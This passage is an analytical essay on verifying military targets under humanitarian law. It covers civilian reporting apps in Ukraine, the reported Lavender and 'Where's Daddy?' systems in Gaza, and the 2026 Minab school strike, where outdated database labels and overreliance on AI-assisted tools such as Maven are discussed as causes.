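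McDonald finds both the narrow and the broad readings unsatisfactory. At its strictest, the narrow reading allows an attack only during the second or so that a message takes to send, which no soldier could time. A broad reading might extend to anyone who works out a tank's location from public photographs and posts it online. But his objection to the narrow reading is weaker than it looks. A soldier who sees a woman with a phone can't tell whether she is reporting his position or calling her sister. Article 50(1) requires him to treat her as a civilian if he is in doubt, so a rule that rarely permits him to shoot her is consistent with it.

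Losing protection does not make the reporting a war crime. Schmitt and Biggerstaff stress that passing on information about military targets breaks no rule of humanitarian law, although a state may be able to prosecute it under domestic law. Ukraine prosecutes people who send such information to the other side. According to UNN, Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation warned in October 2026 that Russian Telegram bots were paying people for photos of strike damage, and that sending the photos was a crime.

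### Shot for holding a phone

Civilians suspected of reporting by phone risk being shot, however lawyers settle these questions. DeGroote recounts that the first war crimes trial in Ukraine after the invasion ended with the conviction of a Russian soldier who had shot a civilian he suspected of using a phone to report the soldier's position. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, quotes another Russian soldier: "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." HCSS adds that a cynic might suspect the Russian authorities of planting the story to excuse such killings.

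If troops think this way, everyone with a phone is at risk, whether or not they have ever sent a report, so an army that asks residents for help also endangers their neighbours. This is a strong argument against expecting civilians to confirm targets routinely. It also affects which precautions count as feasible, since a check is a poor precaution if it saves one family but gets someone else shot.

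### Safer ways to ask

Supporters of civilian reporting can reply that giving the army general information is not direct participation in hostilities. The American law of war manual, which Schmitt and Biggerstaff quote, refers to information "of immediate use in combat operations". Telling the army that a factory now repairs tanks does not meet that standard.

The reply is sound, but it gives the least protection to the people whose answers are most useful. A ground check has to be recent and about a particular target, and both requirements bring the answer closer to direct participation in hostilities. Checking by drone afterwards partly solves this problem. A resident can explain days in advance what a building is for, and a drone can take the last look, so nobody has to stand near the target with a phone just before the strike. This works better for a fixed target, such as a repair workshop,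 than for a moving one, such as a column of trucks.

According to DeGroote, most scholars think humanitarian law allows a state to encourage civilians to contribute, while a minority, including Cameron and Chetail, argue that encouraging direct participation violates the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. DeGroote accepts that the apps may be lawful but wants them to open with a warning that users may become targets, sometimes lawful ones. He writes that eVorog gave no such warning, probably for fear of discouraging people. The Digital Ministry has urged senders to be careful and to reach the chatbot only through Diia or its official link. This advice may help them avoid impostors, but it doesn't cover the risk of becoming a target.

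DeGroote also wants the reporting tool kept apart from Diia. He considers eVorog a military objective, so a Russian attack on it could disable an app that people need for taxes and passports. He thinks Ukraine could easily have built it separately, as it did with ePPO. McDonald adds that people can hardly remain neutral if they cannot use public services without carrying a reporting tool. But neither discusses the risk that separation would create at checkpoints, where an app that exists only to report Russian positions would be far more incriminating than a government app that millions of people have for ordinary reasons.

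### Keeping an operator at the end

Drone makers have their own reasons for keeping a person involved. According to Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He said an operator always orders the final strike, to keep civilians from being hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter also said an operator makes the final decision.

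Camouflage explains why software misses real targets. Mistaking a civilian's van for an army lorry is a different fault, but an operator can help with both. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to steer the last part of an attack themselves, partly because they notice when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. This is still a remote check, because the operator is watching through the drone's camera.

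The companies' assurance may not hold for long, or for every unit. Matviyuk himself wants to reduce the operator's role. In October 2026 Vasyl Martyshchenko reported for Radio Svoboda on Ukrainian forces' use of AI, under a headline that quoted someone saying the drones now find and hit targets "without an operator". The report also quoted a description of software that can detect a target from a kilometre away and guide the drone towards it when the pilot may not see the target.

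## Lavender and the brief human check in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used software to pick out people, estimating from their records whether they belonged to an armed group. In Ukraine, where software helps soldiers find vehicles, the person who reviews a detection can usually see the vehicle on the screen. Membership in an armed group rarely shows in an image, so a reviewer in Gaza could test a suggestion only by looking at the evidence behind it, which officers who did this work say they seldom did.

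### The account of six officers

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the +972 Magazine investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), published on 3 April. All six had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and all remained anonymous.

They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned what known members had in common and searched for those features in the rest of the population. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The list held about 37,000 people at its longest, most of them supposedly junior members.

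In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a man at home had to cross-check evidence that he was a senior commander, find out where he lived and confirm in real time that he was there. The officers said the army dropped most of these checks for junior members of Hamas. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the rest of the list without examining the raw intelligence.

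One senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. Hearing a voice was enough to tell. The strike could go ahead if the expected number of civilian deaths was within the permitted limit, reportedly 15 or 20 for each junior member in the first weeks.

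A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have reached his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. One officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two, but according to the same article the army did not approve general use of the list until about two weeks into the war. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking system some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. The article does not establish how many people on the list the army attacked, so we cannot take 10% of 37,000 and conclude that the army killed 3,700 wrongly listed people.

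### The military's reply

The Israeli military denied most of this. Its full statement, in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and that it used no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and officers to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

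The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. In a recording obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, which is a form of prediction, and said his staff then set a threshold. He was talking about the fighting of May 2021, so the military may have used the tool differently in 2023.

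The rest of the reply concerns what the directives required, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if the army had a rule requiring independent examination and commanders relaxed it under pressure. In mid-2024, the British defence think tank RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but it thought the evidence pointed to a use of AI that put speed ahead of accuracy.

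The New York Times' later article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* describes an order that let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order closely matches what Abraham's sources said about civilian deaths, but the article does not show how long anyone spent checking a name. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

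In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The film is only partly independent of the 2024 article. Abraham worked on both, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the original six. The larger number still makes it less likely that the story came from a few unusual units or resentful officers. Kampmark (2026) reports in *The language of extermination* that the Israeli military accused the filmmakers of presenting a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it plans strikes.

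### Where the army could have caught errors

Renato Wolf, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, uses the two reported systems to work out where an army can verify a target that software helps to choose. His paper, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), does not assume that the army used them as the officers said. He argues that the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. Otherwise an army could carefully decide whom it may attack but lawfully be careless in identifying those people.

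| Stage | What the army decides | What Abraham's sources described |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups of people it may lawfully attack | All members of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank |
| Choice of method | Whether people, software or both sort individuals into that group | Software, after staff had checked one sample |
| Choice of features | Which signs count as evidence of membership, and how strong they must be | Patterns learned from known members, with a movable threshold |
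| Classification | Whether this person belongs to the group | A high score, then a check that the target was male |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this place is the one on the list | An alert that he had reached his family home |

Software probably played no part in deciding which kinds of people could lawfully be targeted, but a mistake in that decision could still have spread through the whole list. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the army labelled such people "Hamas operatives" in the data, the software would give higher scores to others with similar communication patterns. The sample might not have revealed this error either, because staff tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and a rescue worker on the Hamas government's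 payroll could pass that test without being a fighter.

The choice of method is between sorting by people alone and faster sorting with software. If people alone would mistakenly list fewer civilians, Wolf counts using them as a possible precaution, which the law requires only if feasible. For the choice of features, the first precaution he proposes is to measure how many false positives they produce, which the army reportedly did. A sample of several hundred names is large enough, since a result of 90% from 400 names has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the result applies only to the threshold and the definition of membership in use when staff drew the sample.

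Lavender relied on proxy features, which only correlate with what makes a person a lawful target. Wolf's example is a uniform. An army may attack soldiers because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is a very reliable sign that they do. Members of armed groups in Gaza mostly avoid such reliable signs, so software has to combine many weak ones. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 mentions weak signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Neither makes anyone a lawful target, and many civilians do both in wartime.

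Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, call Lavender's technique positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a small group of confirmed militants and a much larger group whose status nobody has established. It then scores each person in the larger group by how closely they resemble the confirmed cases. A score of 80 therefore need not mean an 80% chance that the person is a militant. To find the actual chance, someone has to check people with that score against other evidence.

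The threshold determines how many mistakes get through. In Wolf's invented example, people who show every incriminating feature are real targets 99% of the time, but half of all real targets don't show every feature. If the army lowers the threshold to catch more of them, it also catches more civilians. This effect is large in Gaza because of the size of its population. A list of 37,000 names that is 90% correct includes 3,700 people by mistake, about 0.16% of the residents who belong to no armed group. If a lower threshold raised that share to 0.5% and also added 5,000 real members, more than 11,000 people would be listed by mistake, or 23% of the names.

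B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Wolf allows a commander to weigh missed fighters against endangered civilians when setting the threshold. But a shortage of targets does not make a man with a middling score more likely to be a fighter. If the threshold fell only because the air force had run out of targets, the army was accepting weaker evidence to carry out more strikes.

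Even if every name on the list is correct, the army can still find the wrong person. An army that draws up a list of names from data and then looks for those people has to both classify and identify them. Soldiers who meet a stranger with a rifle only have to classify him, and a team sent after a named commander only has to identify him. +972 Magazine does not explain how "Where's Daddy?" worked, but its sources describe phones as an unreliable way to identify people. People in Gaza constantly changed phones, lost them or gave them to relatives. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had passed their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

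These errors compound. Suppose that 90% of the names are right, that 90% of the phones are still with the person on the list, and that 90% of those people are still at home when the bomb falls. If the three are independent, only 73% of the strikes will hit a house with the right man in it. The army's sample measured only the share of names that were right.

### Why the approving officer was not a second check

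Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch the software's mistakes. The reviewer can recheck some of the data the software used and ask whether the result seems plausible, or apply a test the software has not applied. Wolf counts the check that a target was a man as the second kind. It could catch a woman whom Lavender had listed, or a phone that a man had given to his wife.

The check did not protect civilian men. B. would have approved a rescue worker as readily as a fighter, so his approval of a man did not change the odds that the man was a fighter. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If one in five of the people on the list by mistake were women, removing all of them would cut the share of wrong names from 10% to about 8%.

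An officer in this position is in the loop, but if he sees only a name and a score, he knows only the software's result. Looking at it for an hour would hardly help him more than looking for 20 seconds. He would need the raw intelligence to check it. An analyst who read the messages behind a score might notice that the suspicious contact was the man's brother, but would still be checking the same data the software used. If the messages came from the phone's previous owner, the analyst could repeat the software's error and would need another source to discover it.

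The officers also had no real power to refuse. They told Abraham that the army expected them to treat Lavender's decision almost as an order. The process therefore fell far short of the standard Israel's Supreme Court set in 2006, which required "most thoroughly verified" information.

One source defended the short review by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". That is often true of a rocket crew about to fire, but it is less convincing for a junior member asleep at home, who will probably still be a member next week. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working 12 hours a day could finish in ten or eleven days. Ten minutes may not be enough, and the army may not have had 50 analysts to spare. But analysts could have spent days checking membership before a strike and left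 only the location check until the end.

Delay is a military disadvantage if the men on the list are preparing to fight an invading army, and Wolf would let commanders take that into account. The officers, however, described pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. If that account is accurate, much of the time pressure came from the government.

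### What a ground check could have meant

In the first weeks, the army could not feasibly have checked every name on the list from the ground. Most strikes took place in areas its troops had not reached, and a patrol sent to confirm that one junior fighter was at home would have had to fight its way there. An informant who knew the family could have said whether the man belonged to Hamas and still had his phone, but no army has informants close to tens of thousands of people, and a resident who asked about a neighbour's whereabouts would have been in great danger.

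That alone did not permit the attacks. The army could have waited until a man's behaviour confirmed that he was a fighter, for example when he carried munitions or entered a military post. He would usually be away from his children at that point. According to one of Abraham's sources, the army preferred homes because it was "much easier to bomb a family's home". Waiting would have let many fighters escape, which is a real military disadvantage. But bombing a man at home meant attacking someone whom nobody had seen acting as a fighter, in the place where a mistake would kill the most civilians.

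The army also seems to have had better information about some homes than the officers' check required. An officer in *NAZA* said he knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its normal life, with a man talking to his wife or a baby crying, before he cleared the strike. Abraham and Szor present this as evidence that he knew whom the bomb would kill. If the army could hear the man, it might also have compared his voice with an earlier recording of the person on the list. That would still be a remote check, but unlike a phone's location, it would test who was there. Israel also used facial recognition in Gaza, according to Ynetnews. This identifies the person rather than a phone, though a camera can rarely see a face inside a house at night.

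When the army could not establish a target's location, it sometimes attacked a larger area. B. told +972 Magazine that the army had destroyed four buildings to kill someone it knew was in one of them. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a republished investigation based on interviews with 15 intelligence officers, describes a similar strategy against commanders hidden in tunnels. In both cases, uncertainty about the target's position increased the danger to everyone nearby, when it should have led the army to look further.

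Another source told Abraham that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior one. This is understandable when analysts are scarce, but it is nearly the opposite of what the law requires, at least on Schmitt and Schauss's view that an attacker needs more certainty as the value of the target falls. If a strike may kill 15 members of a family, there is more reason to check when the intended target is a foot soldier than when he commands a brigade.

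### Whether more data and speed spare civilians

There is a good case for using such software. An analyst working without it also makes mistakes, and a tool that compares many sources may detect that a suspect's phone has changed hands or that his family has returned. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why classification with software should produce more false positives than classification without it. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Software can also make an army's standards easier to examine, because programmers have to turn qualitative legal judgements into precise parameters, as Vestner (2024) explains in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*. A court could ask why a threshold changed from 70 to 60 overnight, whereas it cannot inspect a commander's sense of "reasonable certainty".

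Speed can also help if the army uses the time it saves for verification. If software sorts the files in minutes, analysts have longer to read the doubtful ones. The officers said the army instead used that time to attack more people.

Ben Daniel's main objection is that even if technology makes each strike more precise, it encourages an army to carry out far more of them. The Israeli army says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The daily rate was therefore roughly three times as high. If better software halved the share of mistaken strikes while the number of strikes tripled, there would still be 50% more mistakes.

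The increase was a human decision, and another army could use the same software to attack fewer targets more carefully. Ben Daniel replies that without AI Israel could not have killed on this scale or given each strike the appearance of a legal decision. His point about legal appearance is stronger than his point about scale. In the newspaper account he cites, Netanyahu also said, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. An air force can destroy buildings without a list of names. It is harder to see how officers could have approved thousands of attacks on individual men without software to name them.

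He also objects that humanitarian law assesses attacks one at a time and so doesn't address the combined effect of thousands. Wolf's stages partly answer this, because the threshold and the choice of training data affect every later strike. If Article 57 covers those choices, a court could find them unlawful without reconstructing each bombing. But Wolf accepts that precautions may do little about the wider concern that such systems make armed violence seem normal.

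Verification also cannot protect civilians from an army that intends to kill them. Abraham and Szor conclude that the military killed families in Gaza deliberately and that the presence of a target was often incidental. The military denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the filmmakers are right, a more accurate target list would have changed which families died but might not have greatly reduced the number of families killed.

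## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during classes. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The planners had the right coordinates for the building and attacked it because a US database still listed it as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. In Gaza, by contrast, officers had reportedly approved strikes on houses without being sure who was inside.

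By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. Investigators had reportedly almost finished it months before, and blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. The building's history is much more certain, because anyone can check it on satellite images.

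### From naval base to school

Images from 2013 show the building inside an Iranian naval base, and by 2016 a partition separated it from the base, according to PolitiFact. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the site lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, blue and pink walls, and the markings of a sports field on its asphalt.

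The rest of the compound remained military. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty International's finding that guided weapons directly struck 12 structures there as well as the school. New walls had also separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022. A lawful target, a school and a clinic therefore stood side by side on one block, and a planner had to establish what each building was for.

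Hegseth alleged at a briefing on 10 March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, found nothing to suggest that any part of the Minab school was in military use. The school may have had some affiliation with the IRGC's navy, according to Newser, but that alone would not have made it a lawful target.

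### The analyst's note of 2019

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, oversees MIDB, the official database from which US forces develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes these details from a Los Angeles Times report, which also explains how a correct observation about the school failed to reach anyone who could act on it.

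In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and flagged this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so commanders never received the note. At least one other intelligence database also lacked a link to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. A reviewer who starts from that entry and cannot see the note is likely to repeat the old label, so several such reviews are weaker verification than they appear.

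Accounts differ on how the building was labelled. Most say it was still listed with the naval base. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the commentator dolos makes the plausible guess that the whole facility had a single reference number in MIDB, in which case the school would have had the same status as the buildings next door. Newser relays a different version, in which someone had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. That would be a worse failure, because someone would have assessed this particular building and got it wrong.

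The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls, the entrances and the play area were in place, and an analyst had noticed the changes. Either nobody checked the imagery to see whether the label was still right, or somebody did and still saw the naval building that the file described. The Kunduz gunship crew made a mistake like the second when it accepted an overhang as an arch.

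Old labels become a serious problem when an army uses many of them at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the sites in a target database change their use each year. After ten years, about 90% of the labels (0.99¹⁰) would still be correct, so a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 96 wrong labels, compared with 10 after one year. Few of the 96 would be schools, but nobody could tell which ones without rechecking the whole list. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US forces' target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database system.

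### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Senior commanders knew that the data was old, if CNN's sources are right. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN article by Cohen, reports that they bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

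Common Dreams also quotes CNN's reporting that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated. Both articles rely on CNN's three sources, so they do not corroborate the story. The claim fits what others have reported about the database, but it is less clear how specific the warnings were. Nothing published so far shows that anyone told a commander before the attack that this building was a school.

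American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted them. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A shortage of trained staff might explain why the re-vetting did not happen, but it wouldn't excuse a plan that needed more verified targets than the staff could supply.

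Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that US and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the campaign. That is about one every three minutes. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 3,000 for the first days, but its figure may cover a longer period.

### The attack and the number of dead

Reports disagree on how many missiles hit the school. Crust News says two, Just Security says three, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) says at least one. The number matters because, according to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to an interior prayer room after the first impact and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

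Someone watching live video might have seen children or arriving parents and stopped the later missiles, if those had not yet left their ships. It is unknown whether anyone was watching. A Tomahawk has no crew to notice a playground, so the last human check normally comes before launch. If the operators had programmed all the missiles in advance, the whole attack depended on the target file.

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. A day later, ProPublica reports, the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk hitting the area next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, officials told The New York Times (2026). The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules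 out a missile aimed at the base that went astray, and makes misidentification the most likely explanation.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports a count by independent investigators that differs by one from the local prosecutor's. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) and a letter from senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) give higher figures. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave Reuters (2026) a figure for students alone.

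| Who gives the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Independent investigators, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, in AP | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, in Reuters | No total | 150 students |
| Letter from senators, U.S. Senate | At least 175 | About 120 |
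| Bloomberg Government | About 180 | No figure |

The two lowest totals are probably the most reliable. The prosecutor breaks his down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. An Iranian official had little reason to understate the deaths, and his count is lower than the one state media had announced. It also matches the UN mission's figures. The mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them to the strike in the city of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at the school. The figure of 168 seems to have changed meaning as it was repeated, because AP uses it for everyone killed and CNN for children only. Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, although most of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

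### What the investigators have and have not released

The military has officially released very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also called the case complex and promised to publish the findings when the inquiry ended. Trump has said that "mistakes are made", but in July he told Fox News he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

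According to Cohen, Pentagon analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two cover simple questions, such as whether the weapon hit its target, and within a week of the Minab strike they had indicated American responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. Cohen also reports that a general from outside CENTCOM ran a separate investigation and submitted a first version in April, which CENTCOM then kept.

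An American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the case needed a body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the faulty label and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of CNN's sources said both could have been done at the same time. CENTCOM also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while its forces were still bombing Iran. Other old entries from the same database may have been on the target lists for that bombing, and the people checking them could not learn from the mistake.

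In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings and an unclassified account of what went wrong. The Minab report was still not public seven and a half months after the strike, whereas the military had published a detailed report on the Kunduz hospital strike in just under seven months.

### Human error and the role of AI

Officials at first ruled out AI as a cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this view to former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The New York Times also reported in March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and the preliminary inquiry blamed a common kind of human error. If Bloomberg's October report is accurate, however, the full investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

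The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the mistake had two parts. First, the database listed a school as a military building. AI almost certainly didn't cause that, because the site had changed by 2016 and an analyst flagged the change in 2019, long before this campaign. Second, nobody caught the error before the launch. People may have missed it partly because they trusted software that processed the entry, and investigators could fairly call that both human error and overreliance on AI.

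The software in question is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes. It grew out of Project Maven and processes satellite and surveillance data to highlight places of interest. Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic, works inside it. The public evidence about both is uneven:

- American officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts to identify possible targets in the Iran campaign, according to Gbele.
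- The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven. Both could be right if the software mostly selected and ranked entries that were already in a database.
- No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude processed the entry for the school. Gbele and Just Security both discuss this only as a possibility.
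- Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used its software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.
- The finding of overreliance on AI, as Crust News relays it, does not name a system or explain what people relied on it to do.

Just Security suggests that if the Maven software took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike package "with a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a target on a modern map, with a rank and a recommended weapon, may not realise that one line of the data behind it is ten years old.

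Gbele's article suggests another way automation bias could have contributed to the strike. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery and uses Maven to highlight what analysts should look at. If Maven highlighted nothing at the school, a busy analyst might have taken that as a sign that nothing had changed. This would leave little trace, because there would be no alert for investigators to find. Nobody has reported that this happened. The full report could settle the question by stating whether anyone opened a recent image of the site.

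The Pentagon's cuts to its work on preventing civilian harm may also have contributed to the strike. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the office responsible for this work, and a staff member there with a map of Iranian schools might have caught the error. But no published account identifies a review that the office would have carried out at Minab and didn't. The faulty entry had also gone uncorrected for years while the office was better staffed, so more staff would have helped only if someone had asked them to compare their maps with the target list.

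### Which second check was feasible

The United States probably could not have posted an observer outside the school gate. Minab is in a hostile country, and a spy or informant watching buildings beside an IRGC base would have risked prison or death. The United States may have had informants in the region, but it could hardly have sent one to each of hundreds of sites without revealing that an attack was coming. Just Security calls the site a "non-denied access environment", which is accurate for satellites but hard to accept for observers on the ground.

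A recent satellite image was easy to get. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces a commercial one from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike. It shows the walled-off school with people in front of the building, and grounds and walls that seem to have been painted since September 2024. It also shows new gates and probable guard posts in the IRGC compound. This one image could have confirmed the military target and raised serious doubts about the school. Another satellite photographed the site at 10:23 on the morning of the attack, too late to help the planners.

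The Asser Institute also thinks recent imagery clearly showed a school. Its list of signs includes school bags and brightly coloured shoes, which no satellite image would have shown clearly, but the painted walls, play areas and sports fields are enough on their own to identify a school.

But a new image is still a remote check, and an analyst who expects a naval compound might mistake a painted court for a place where sailors exercise. Public sources are better at correcting that expectation. The school had its own website, and Reuters found that archived copies gave its position next to the IRGC compound. Albergotti's sources said an internet search would have shown the school. Gbele cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who argues that since journalists identified the building from open sources alone, military staff could have too.

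Each target on CENTCOM's list came with coordinates, which a planner can enter into a public map without already suspecting an error. Journalists had the advantage of hindsight because they knew which building to look up, whereas CENTCOM had thousands of targets. But software could check the whole list against the map and pass any conflicts to a person.

Open sources can provide part of what a ground check would. A school's website comes from people who work in the building and know how it is used. It is also independent of the DIA's files, which its writers had never seen. But an analyst can't ask a website follow-up questions, and the site may stay online after the school has closed. An enemy who knew that armies consulted public maps could also mark a barracks as a kindergarten.

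For these reasons, open sources are better for questioning a military label than for confirming one. If a map and a database conflict, an analyst should get a new image and check further. If the map entry turns out to be false, the army loses some time. The method also works only for places that leave a public trace. It would have found the aid group's office in Kabul if someone had known to look, but the homes of the families in Gaza had no websites, so it would have done little for them.

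### Why urgency is a weak excuse here

The planners at Minab had more time to check their target than a crew watching three trucks drive towards a city, which has to decide before the trucks disappear. The building had stood in the same place since before 2013, and the planners could have checked it at any time before the war. The United States and Israel chose when the war would begin, so any time pressure was of their own making, and it is a weak excuse when waiting would have lost them nothing.

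Forces can verify fixed targets long before they fire, so reviewers don't have to keep pace with a strike rate of one target every three minutes. As a rough illustration, if each of 2,000 targets needed half an hour with a recent image and a public map, the work would take 1,000 hours. Twenty-five analysts working ten hours a day could finish in four days.

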